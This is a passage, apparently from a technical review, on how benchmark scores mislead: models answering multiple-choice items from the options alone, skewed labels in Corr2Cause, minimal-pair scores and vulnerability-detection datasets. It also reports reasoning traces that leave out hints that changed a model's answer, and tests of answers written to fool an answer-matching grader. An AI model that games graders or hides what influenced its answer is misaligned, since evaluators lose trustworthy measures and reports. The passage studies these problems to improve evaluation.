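Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the items, and "A" was correct for 29% of them, so it scored above chance the way a constant predictor does on a skewed test. The other four models scored above chance because of the text of the options. To check this, Ovcharov moved the correct option of 400 items to each of the four positions. If a model ignores the text, its four accuracies are the rates at which it picks each position, so they must average 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy depended strongly on position, at 12% with the correct option first and 65% with it last, but it still averaged 36%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50%.

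The exam's options are complete legal statements, which helps to explain these results. In one item about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions" and one of the wrong options is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is the wording of Ukraine's civil code, so a model that knows the code could recognise it. By contrast, the options in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, only point to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"). Without the question, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam, no better than guessing.

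### What the options add to the question

In ordinary use a model sees the question too, so a choices-only score doesn't settle how much the options help. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared several formats on 27 models and 15 benchmarks:

- The model sees only the question and writes its own answer.
- It sees the question and the options, reasons, and picks an option.
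- It sees only the options, reasons, and picks one.
- It reasons about the question first, and sees the options only afterwards.
- "None of the above" replaces one of the options. With k options, it replaces the correct one in 1/k of the items.

Let A_MC be a model's accuracy with the question and options, and A_FT its accuracy when it writes a free-text answer. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

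E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

With k = 4, A_MC = 0.80 and A_FT = 0.60, this gives

E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10

The formula is easier to interpret after rearranging it:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The part in brackets is the score of a model that answers every item it can solve in free text and guesses at random on the rest. Here that score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. The options raised accuracy by 20 points. Random guessing explains 10 of those points, and E is the other 10.

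Models that could reason after seeing the options gained the most from them. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, gained even more. Almost every model scored higher on multiple choice than on free text, even after Raman and colleagues added the expected gain from guessing to the free-text score. When non-reasoning models reasoned before seeing the options and then had to reply with a single letter, multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance. This format doesn't stop most reasoning models from reasoning about the options, because they can't reply with only a letter.

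E has a ceiling that makes strong models hard to compare. Since A_MC can't exceed 1, E can't exceed (1 − A_FT) × (k − 1)/k. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so on four-option items its E couldn't exceed 0.17, however well it used the options. This partly explains why the three reasoning models with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

Some of E has causes other than cheating. A model that makes a small calculation error can pick the option nearest its result when that result isn't listed. For reasoning models, this happened in about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them. Options can also clarify a vague question. E therefore measures how much the format helps, but explaining why it helps requires separate evidence.

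When models saw only the answer choices and not the question, reasoning models were 12.6 points ahead of the others. Introducing a "none of the above" option cut this lead to 5.3 points. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick. They were more discriminating when they could see the question, but DeepSeek R1 70B still had a recall of 0.58 on "none of the above", meaning it chose a wrong option for 42% of the items where the correct answer was missing.

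Harder options did not reliably give away less of the answer. On the rescaled measure in the first table, most non-reasoning models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, but two Mistral models gained more. Reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's. The classifier trained by Chandak and colleagues also had a higher rescaled score on MMLU-Pro (0.34) than on MMLU (0.19). A language model wrote most of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that model's style.

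### Is success without the question a flaw?

Balepur and colleagues argue that when a model answers correctly from the options alone, this is not always a fault in the model or the test. They gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question, and with reasoning on or off. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing would score about 25%.

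Balepur and colleagues found that reasoning significantly raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, though it raised ordinary accuracy in most of them. Raman and colleagues found a large lead for reasoning models, but they compared different models, which also differ in training and general ability. Comparing each model with itself, as Balepur and colleagues mostly did, isolates the effect of reasoning better, and their results suggest that much of the lead has other causes.

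To find out how the models chose, the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before answering) from three models on ARC. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns among the options, or tried to work out the missing question. Of the successful traces in which the model guessed a question, 83% contained a guess with the same meaning as the original, compared with 9% of the unsuccessful ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

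A model that works out a question from its possible answers is using knowledge and inference, not just matching surface patterns. But the 83% leaves out every trace that guessed no question, so it isn't the share of items the models solved this way. It also doesn't show that the models guessed the question before choosing an answer. A model that had already chosen the right option would find it easier to think of the right question. It might also have seen the item in training, which Balepur and colleagues can't rule out, though none of the guesses matched the original word for word.

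The researchers checked the traces in three ways. Models usually kept the same answer when they had to reason first. GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct one, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks show that the traces fit the answers and reveal fairly obvious changes, but a subtler cue could still influence an answer without appearing in the trace.

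Such omissions are common in other tests. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Three methods of judging what counts as an acknowledgement gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 points on the same cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can leave out the hint and still faithfully represent the model's reasoning. A more direct test, used in *Thought Branches* (2025), is to make the model continue many times from different points in its reasoning and see how its answers shift. Nobody has yet reported this test for the choices-only traces. These traces are good evidence that models can recover missing questions, but weak evidence of how often this explains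 their success.

Whether such success is a flaw also depends on what the test is for. Recognising the wording of the civil code is at least related to legal knowledge, but an answer found without the passage or premises is no evidence that a model can reason from them. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well on SuperGPQA with the question hidden as with it shown, at least when they answered without reasoning. Their ordinary scores on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well they used the questions.

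### BenchMarker's test for harmful shortcuts

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into an automatic check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try to answer an item from its options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether each guess means the same as the real question. BenchMarker flags the item as having a shortcut if a majority of the three models find the right answer but not the right question.

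In one example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a harmful shortcut. Or it might reason that the other three don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can. BenchMarker would flag only the first case.

The check makes the problem look much smaller on some benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of MMLU, 23% of SocialIQA (a test of social common sense) and 31% of HellaSwag. Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks in the study left the ranking of ten models unchanged. Average accuracy across benchmarks was 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest, so the flagged items were not easier.

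The result suggests that models mostly don't rely on these shortcuts when they can see the question. If they did, the flagged items should be easier. But BenchMarker may also select items that are hard for another reason, such as bad wording, which makes a question difficult both to guess from its options and to answer.

GPT-5 is a reasonably reliable judge. It agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 items (kappa 0.61), compared with 64% for a rule that never flags anything. But the annotators only decided whether the guessed question matched the real one, so their agreement doesn't show that a mismatch means a harmful shortcut. A model that knows three options are false can choose the fourth without any idea what the question is, and BenchMarker would flag that item. It would also pass an item that the models had memorised along with its question. This matters for TruthfulQA because a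 separate BenchMarker check found 47% of its items online. The 6% is therefore probably too low an estimate of how many items models can answer without the intended skill.

BenchMarker also shows a drawback of adding harder options. In MMLU-Pro, it rated wrong options as implausible in 17% of items, up from 7% in MMLU, and found more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. For example, the correct answer to a question about how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", but a model also wrote "does not change" as a wrong option. Such duplicates lower accuracy only because models have to choose between two right answers.

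### Free-text answers and pooled options

Leaving out the answer options removes the cues they contain. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, a model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem, so its task is usually easier than judging an answer without a reference.

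They tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset where a program can check free-text answers exactly. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with exact check (π) |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching to a reference, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
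| Judging without a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the errors made by ordinary multiple choice, the model got the item right with options but wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement (π) was much lower, so it often credited the model for different items.

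The results were similar for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where people graded the free-text answers. The best matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the models' rankings changed on both benchmarks. Answer matching was often no more expensive to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they had options.

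The main drawback is that many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options or have several right answers. Removing these questions cut the two benchmarks by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Models may also learn to write answers that the matcher wrongly accepts. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that were wordy, hedged between several possibilities, or contradicted themselves. These tricks mostly lowered scores, and grading answers as simply right or wrong was more robust than giving partial credit. One small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, was far too lenient and sometimes accepted every answer in a set. The tricks were simple and the same for every item, so a model trained against a particular matcher might find more effective ones.

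*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the options but makes them harder to eliminate. It combines the options of several questions about the same text into one list, and the model must assign a different option to each question. With five four-option questions, the list has 20 options, and the chance of guessing all five answers falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,860,480. A model that relied on ruling out three bad options will lose points, while one that recognises the right answers should lose none, provided that no option from another question also fits.

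On QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages, pooling the options lowered accuracy by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash but by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. The added length of the list doesn't explain this, because every text model scored at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice when the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions. Pooling still shows the correct answer, so a strong model can recognise it, while free text requires the model to produce it. This difference between the two studies may be why the pattern appears to contradict the finding that reasoning models exploit options most. Eltahir and colleagues also had the models answer with little or no reasoning.

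Neither method helps much with yes/no reasoning items. A free-text answer to "Does it follow?" is still "yes" or "no", and pooling the options of several such questions adds no new ones. Any cues in these items are in the premises, the conclusion or the wording of the question.

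## One benchmark with both problems: inferring cause from correlation

Corr2Cause is a yes/no test of whether a model can infer causes from statistical facts. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated it from artificial causal structures with letters as variable names, so general knowledge doesn't help. Both skew and shortcuts affect the scores, because most of the correct answers are "no" and the wording of a question partly predicts its answer.

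### Why most of the answers are "no"

Each item has a premise, which lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables, and a hypothesis about two of them. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, give an example with three variables, here slightly reworded:

> A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

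The correct answer is "yes". The item rules out hidden variables, so A and B must each have a direct link to C. If C caused both, or if A influenced B through C, then A and B would correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point into C (A → C ← B). This makes C a common effect of A and B, also called a collider.

Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is held fixed. Three causal graphs fit this premise: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the premise. "A directly causes C" holds only in the first, so the correct answer is "no". The same answer applies to hypotheses that are false in all the graphs, so "no" covers both false hypotheses and those that the premise leaves open.

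For each pair of variables, Jin and colleagues generated six hypotheses: a direct cause in either direction, an indirect cause in either direction, a common effect and a common cause. The first four exclude one another, so at least three of the six are invalid even when the premise determines the whole graph. Three variables have three pairs and can form five statistically distinguishable patterns, which gives 90 hypotheses. Only three are valid, all from the collider pattern: A causes C, B causes C, and A and B have a common effect. With six variables, the valid share rises to 18.85%, probably because larger graphs contain more colliders, which help determine the direction of other arrows.

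The benchmark's original test set has 2,246 items, of which 342 (15.23%) are valid. Jin and colleagues later removed duplicates, such as "A directly causes B" generated once as a claim about A and again as a claim about B, which left 1,162 test items. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports that 180 of these (15.49%) are valid. The valid share is higher in the whole de-duplicated dataset, including the training items, at 18.57%, because 96% of all items have six variables, compared with 45% of the test items.

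Always answering "yes" gets an F1 of 26.4 on the original test set and 26.8 on the newer one. Calculating this baseline from the share of "yes" labels in the whole dataset (18.57%) would give 31.3, which is about five points too high.

### Reading the published scores

Jin and colleagues gave the original test to 17 models that had not trained on the task. Their main metric was F1 for "yes", and they also reported accuracy, precision and recall. The paper has no false positive rates, but they follow from the other figures:

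FPR = recall × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

GPT-4 had a recall of 47.66% and a precision of 20.92%, so

FPR = 0.4766 × (0.1523 / 0.8477) × (0.7908 / 0.2092) = 0.324

Its J (recall minus false positive rate) is therefore 0.477 − 0.324 = 0.15. The last two columns below come from this calculation and are not in the paper. F1 is on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | FPR (calculated) | J (calculated) |
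|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 84.77% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15.23% | 26.43 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 31.61% | 27.82 | 86.55% | 78.3% | 0.08 |
| text-davinci-002 | 36.69% | 21.87 | 58.19% | 67.2% | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.46% | 21.69 | 27.78% | 23.1% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa MNLI | 82.50% | 22.79 | 16.96% | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 64.60% | 29.08 | 47.66% | 32.4% | 0.15 |
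| BART MNLI | 78.50% | 33.38 | 35.38% | 13.8% | 0.22 |

No model was more accurate than always answering "no", and GPT-3 Ada matched that accuracy by answering "no" every time. GPT-4 was less accurate than RoBERTa MNLI, an older and much smaller model trained on the MultiNLI dataset described earlier, but had a slightly higher J. RoBERTa MNLI's accuracy came mostly from rarely answering "yes".

F1 has the opposite problem: it can favor models that answer "yes" too often. Curie answered "yes" to every item and got an F1 of 26.43, the value 2p / (1 + p) gives for any model that always answers "yes". That is nearly five points above GPT-3.5. Davinci, which answered "yes" to about 80% of the items, has an F1 five points higher than RoBERTa MNLI's but a lower J.

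Some of these J values are hard to distinguish from zero. The 95% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from about 0 to 0.10 if all 2,246 items are treated as independent. De-duplication later removed 1,084 of them, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-4's J is clearly above zero even after allowing for this.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the models were close to random, which is broadly right. But they leave out the "always yes" baseline, whose F1 of 26.43 is the highest expected from any strategy that ignores the items. The highest baseline in their table is a "uniform" guesser with an F1 of 20.38. Twelve of the 17 models beat that guesser, including text-davinci-002, whose J is negative. Only seven beat "always yes", and five of those seven answered "yes" to at least 79% of the items.

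The uniform baseline's published scores also don't match its description. According to the paper, it picks each label half the time, so its recall and accuracy should be about 50% and its F1 about 23. Its published recall is 31.29% and its accuracy 62.78%, which means that it answered "yes" to 32% of the items. A fair coin would essentially never give so few "yes" answers on 2,246 items. A guesser choosing evenly among three labels would give about that many, and natural language inference tasks usually have three labels, but the paper doesn't mention such a guesser.

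Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) repeat this comparison in *Structured Thinking Matters*, citing 20.38 as the random baseline for GPT-4's F1 of 29.08. They prefer F1 to accuracy because always answering "no" is right about 80% of the time, but they don't consider the F1 score from always answering "yes".

### The type of question as a cue

Jin and colleagues break down three of the models' scores by the causal relation in the hypothesis. These figures are enough to calculate the number of valid items of each type, and the counts add up to the 342 valid items in the full test set.

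| Relation in the hypothesis | Items | Valid | GPT-4 answers "yes" | GPT-4's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 373 | 121 (32%) | 328 | −0.09 |
| Direct cause (first direction) | 375 | 65 (17%) | 0 | 0 |
| Direct cause (second direction) | 375 | 58 (15%) | 0 | 0 |
| Common cause | 373 | 37 (10%) | 321 | 0.15 |
| Indirect cause (first direction) | 375 | 33 (9%) | 32 | 0.24 |
| Indirect cause (second direction) | 375 | 28 (7%) | 98 | 0.37 |

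The hypothesis alone shows the type of relation, which predicts the label. A claim about a common effect is more than four times as likely to be valid as one about an indirect cause in the second direction, because common effects (colliders) are the structures most clearly identifiable from correlations. But the type of claim doesn't explain why a particular claim is correct, so using it to predict the label is a shortcut.

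A rule that answers "yes" only when the hypothesis mentions a common effect, without using the premise, gets 121 true positives and 252 false positives, for an accuracy of 78.9%, an F1 of 33.8 and a J of 0.22. BART MNLI, the best of the 17 models by F1, scored 78.5%, 33.4 and 0.22, which implies 121 true positives and 262 false positives. The paper doesn't break down BART's results by hypothesis type, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it looks very much as if BART was responding to the phrase about common effects. The paper does break down the results for RoBERTa MNLI, and all of that model's true positives came from hypotheses that mention a common effect.

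The cue raises the no-reasoning baseline for F1 from 26.4 to at least 33.8. The accuracy baseline stays at 84.77%, because "no" is the more common answer for all six types.

GPT-4 rejected all 750 claims about direct causes and accepted 87% of those about common causes and common effects. If it had accepted the same share of each type but chosen the items at random, its expected J would have been about 0.10. So about two thirds of its actual J of 0.15 could come from the type of claim, without any use of the premise. Within common effects, the largest group of valid items, it did slightly worse than chance.

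### High scores that depend on wording

Jin and colleagues also trained 17 models on the original training set, which still contained duplicates. The best, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 of 94.74 and a J of 0.96, far higher than skew or question type could explain.

They then looked for short phrases that go with one label. "A cause for" and "a direct one" went with "no", which fits the table above, since these words occur only in one template for indirect causes. Some phrases with variable names, such as "for D but", also predicted "no". Because of this, they altered the test items in two ways that keep the correct answers the same. One set of items paraphrases the hypothesis, for example replacing "directly causes" with "directly affects", and the other renames the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C become Z, Y and X.

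RoBERTa-Large MNLI's F1 dropped to 55.45 on the paraphrased items and 67.87 on the renamed ones. It had the highest F1 of the 17 trained models on the original items and the second-lowest on the paraphrased ones. Renaming lowered GPT2-Large's F1 even more, from 94.29 to 31.99, not far above the constant predictor's.

For the renamed items, the published breakdown by relation again makes it possible to recover the other scores:

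| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | Original items | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.35% | 91.3% |
| F1 | 94.74 | 67.87 |
| Recall | 97.37% | 60.5% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Accuracy fell by only seven points because the model mostly switched from "yes" to "no", and "no" is usually right. For indirect causes in the second direction, its recall fell from 100% to 17.9%, but its accuracy was 93.6%. Always answering "no" to these items would give 92.5% accuracy. On a skewed test, accuracy can therefore fall only slightly when a shortcut stops working, even if the model now misses most of the positive cases.

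The drop shows that the model's answers depended on names and phrases that have no bearing on the correct label. It doesn't show which cues the model used. The training items name their variables with the first letters of the alphabet, so the model may have done worse on Z, Y and X simply because they were unfamiliar. The model had still learned more than surface patterns, since a J of 0.57 on renamed items is far above chance.

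Jin and colleagues consider the original items safe for testing models that have not trained on the dataset, and recommend adding the altered items for models that have. The original items are less safe than they suggest, because the type of question can raise F1 even for a model that has not trained on the dataset.

### Later models and explicit procedures

Most of the later improvement came from prompts that spell out a method. The usual one is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, which recovers causal structure in a few steps:

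1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that the premise describes as independent, whether outright or with others held fixed.
3. Find the colliders and point their arrows inward.
4. Add any other arrows that are now forced.
5. Check whether the hypothesis holds in every graph that is still possible.

Sgouritsa and colleagues split these steps into eight questions and asked older models the questions one at a time. With PaLM 2, F1 rose from 30 to 64 on the original test set. They also report accuracy close to 100% on items with two to four variables, but this is weak evidence of reasoning. Their test set has no valid items with two or four variables, so a model that always answers "no" would get all of those items right.

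The table shows later results on the de-duplicated test, where always answering "no" gives 84.5% accuracy. The J values are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and method | Accuracy | F1 | J (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, direct answer (2025) | 78.40% | 32.71 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B, graph first (2025) | 78.23% | 48.26 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt (2025) | 86.02% | 64.57 | 0.69 |
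| o3-mini, one prompt (2025) | 90.10% | 66.28 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts (2025) | 93.27% | 79.83 | 0.82 |
| o3-mini, four prompts (2025) | 95.32% | 83.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, one prompt (2026) | 93.55% | 77.48 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, graph first (2026) | 95.81% | 86.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, one prompt (2026) | 95.61% | 85.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, graph first (2026) | 96.47% | 88.58 | 0.86 |

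The Qwen3-32B results are from *Structured Thinking Matters*, which has the model write down a graph of the correlations before it answers. With this method, the model's accuracy barely changed and stayed below that of always answering "no", while its J more than doubled. The paper credits the method with substantially reducing false positives, but the published scores imply that false positives rose from 132 to 191. J improved because the model found 118 of the 180 valid items instead of 61.

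*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compares a single prompt describing the PC algorithm with four prompts that each cover one stage of it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both did much better with four prompts. With either method, o3-mini has higher accuracy and F1 than DeepSeek-R1 but a lower J. DeepSeek-R1 found more of the valid items but also raised more false alarms, so which model is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

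Neither a constant predictor nor the rule about common effects could score this high. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also scored each stage against the correct intermediate result, which is better evidence about the process than the final labels are. o3-mini's F1 was 1.00 for the links, 0.99 for the colliders, 0.95 for the remaining arrows and 0.84 for the hypotheses, so most of its difficulty was in the last stage.

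The 2026 results in the table are from *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. In its method, the model fills in a form with the links, colliders and arrows, then checks the hypothesis against the form. The scores for Qwen3.5-27B are averages over three runs. When the model wrote its analysis as ordinary prose before answering, its F1 was 67.55, compared with 73.01 for a single prompt in the same set of runs. Sun and colleagues treat the lower F1 as a loss, but J was almost the same with the prose (0.64) as without it (0.63), so the main change was that the model answered "yes" more readily.

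Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, report a higher F1 of 93.2 for a system that asks a language model many small questions about interventions and combines the answers in a separate program. This figure is an average over the six relations, so it isn't comparable with the others. It is also based on 7,524 test items, which matches the number of five-variable items in the de-duplicated training set but not the size of either published test set. The paper is also inconsistent about the labels in its new benchmark, which has up to 24 variables. The text describes them all as negative, but a table lists between 16% and 46% of items as positive. If the text is right, always answering "no" would score 100%, compared with 83.2% for their best system.

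Sun and colleagues ran two further experiments that test reasoning more directly. In the first, with the graph written first, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 82.79 on the renamed items and 84.21 on the paraphrased ones, compared with 86.36 on the standard test in the same set of runs. RoBERTa-Large MNLI had lost 27 points on the renamed items and 39 on the paraphrased ones.

In the second, the model saw a hypothesis and a graph but not the premise. For 192 items, the researchers replaced the correct graph with another valid one that reversed the correct answer. The model's answer changed accordingly in 90.1% of them. When the researchers only reordered the entries of the original graph, the answer changed in 1.0%. The final answer therefore depends on the content of the graph. When the model also saw the original premise, which contradicted the new graph, only 28.1% of the answers changed.

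Writing the graph first also greatly improved results on harder problems. On a set of 300 items with seven variables, half of them valid, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 28.42 and a J of only 0.09 with a single prompt. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 66.7. With the graph, F1 rose to 91.87 and J to 0.85, about the same as on the standard test, though this was a single run.

Much of this success depends on the instructions. When the researchers replaced the description of the PC algorithm with a brief request for a causal analysis, Qwen3.5-27B's F1 fell from 86.36 to 36.21, barely above the score of the rule about common effects on the original test, while its accuracy was still 87.26%. Every F1 above 60 in the table comes from a prompt that describes the algorithm, so these scores are good evidence that models can carry out a procedure they are given, but weak evidence that they would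 find it themselves.

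## Testing with reworded items and minimal pairs

The Corr2Cause experiments either renamed the variables, which doesn't change the correct answer, or replaced the graph with one that reverses the answer. Tests like these can reveal shortcuts that a score on the original items can't, and they don't require access to the model's internals.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Two edits to the invented item about the hospital ward catch different faults. The first should leave the answer at "yes", and the second should change it to "no":

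| Way of answering | Ana becomes Maria | "Every nurse" becomes "some nurses" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Passes | Fails |
| "Yes" if the item mentions Ana | Fails | Fails |
| "Yes" if the item contains "every" | Passes | Passes |
| Working out what follows | Passes | Passes |

A model that uses only the rule about "every" passes both tests without reasoning. It would fail if the edit made Ana a doctor instead of a nurse, so a tester needs several kinds of edit.

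McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced an influential early test of this kind, HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models for natural language inference predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. HANS therefore includes premises such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". The suspected rule gives the right answer on half of the items and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT and other models trained on MultiNLI mostly answered "entailment" on both halves.

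HANS only tests for shortcuts that its designers thought of. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) took a more general approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on ten datasets edited existing test items slightly by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. Two nearly identical items with different correct labels are called a minimal pair. Models scored up to 25 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

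### Why shared cues can't raise the pair score

The pair score is the share of minimal pairs in which a model labels both items correctly. A constant predictor gets exactly one item right in every pair, so its pair score is 0. Any fixed rule that uses only features the two items share also scores 0, because it gives both items the same label. The pair score therefore rules out many shortcuts, including those based on the topic, the names and most of the wording.

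A guesser can do better than 0. Suppose it answers "yes" to each item with probability q, independently of its other answers. It gets a pair right if it says "yes" to the positive item and "no" to the negative one, so

expected pair score = q × (1 − q)

The product q(1 − q) is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25. If the guesser varies q based on features that both items in a pair share, for example by answering "yes" more often to long items, its pair score is the average of q(1 − q) across pairs, which still can't exceed 0.25.

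Half the items in a set of minimal pairs are positive, so the formulas given earlier for guessing apply with p = 0.5:

| Share of "yes" answers (q) | Expected accuracy | Expected F1 | Expected pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

The guesser that always says "yes" has the highest F1 and the lowest pair score.

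A pair score of 0.25 can therefore come from guessing alone. But an independent guesser reverses both labels as often as it gets both right, so subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives 0 on average for every q. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call this difference the net score. *VulInstruct* (2025) calls it VP-S, and counts a flaw as found only if the model also explains it correctly.

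The net score is Youden's J calculated on the paired items. Recall is the share of pairs that are correct or get "yes" twice, and the false positive rate is the share that are reversed or get "yes" twice. Subtracting the second from the first cancels out the pairs with two "yes" answers. The pairing itself therefore removes the benefit of shared cues, and J or accuracy would show this just as well. The pair score adds information about how erratic the answers are, since a model with 10% of pairs correct and none reversed has the same J as one with 30% correct and 20% reversed.

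The pair score is also stricter than accuracy. If a model gets 90% of each class right and its errors are independent, its pair score is 81%, so a gap of this size is not evidence of a shortcut.

### Finding flaws in software

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check on the length of an input. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveys 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, a named block of code, contains a vulnerability.

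Most vulnerability detection datasets come from the public history of open-source projects, where developers save each fix as a commit. Dataset builders label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable and the new version as benign, so each fix supplies a minimal pair.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used both reworded items and minimal pairs to test six language models trained to detect vulnerabilities. On a fairly balanced dataset, 11 edits that leave any flaw in place, such as renaming a function's parameters or inserting a comment, lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points. Training on code with the same edit recovered 69% of the lost accuracy, but training on code with a different edit made the average drop about 30% larger. The models had learned to handle particular edits, so passing a rewording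 test after training on similar rewordings is weak evidence of reasoning.

Risse and Böhme then tested the models on 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half their fixed versions. Models trained on the ordinary data averaged below 50% accuracy.

### What a fall from 68% to 3% measures

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. Since 3.0% of the functions are vulnerable, always answering "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 5.7%. On the test split, where 695 of 25,911 functions are vulnerable, the same strategy gives 5.2%.

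Ding and colleagues trained several models on PrimeVul and on BigVul, an older, widely used dataset. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and adds the two constant predictors for comparison.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% | 35.23% | 2.18% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% | 0.89% | 0.53% |
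| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% | 2.30% | 1.24% |
| Always "vulnerable" | PrimeVul | 2.68% | 5.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "benign" | PrimeVul | 97.32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

F1 fell by 65 points between the first two rows while accuracy rose by almost one, because benign functions are more common in PrimeVul. None of the models that Ding and colleagues trained was more accurate on PrimeVul than a classifier that always answers "benign".

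The model's F1 of 3.09% is below the constant predictor's. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged 83 functions, of which 12 were vulnerable, and missed the other 683 vulnerable functions. Those misses made its F1 low, but its precision of 14% was about five times the prevalence, so the low F1 doesn't mean the model was worse than guessing.

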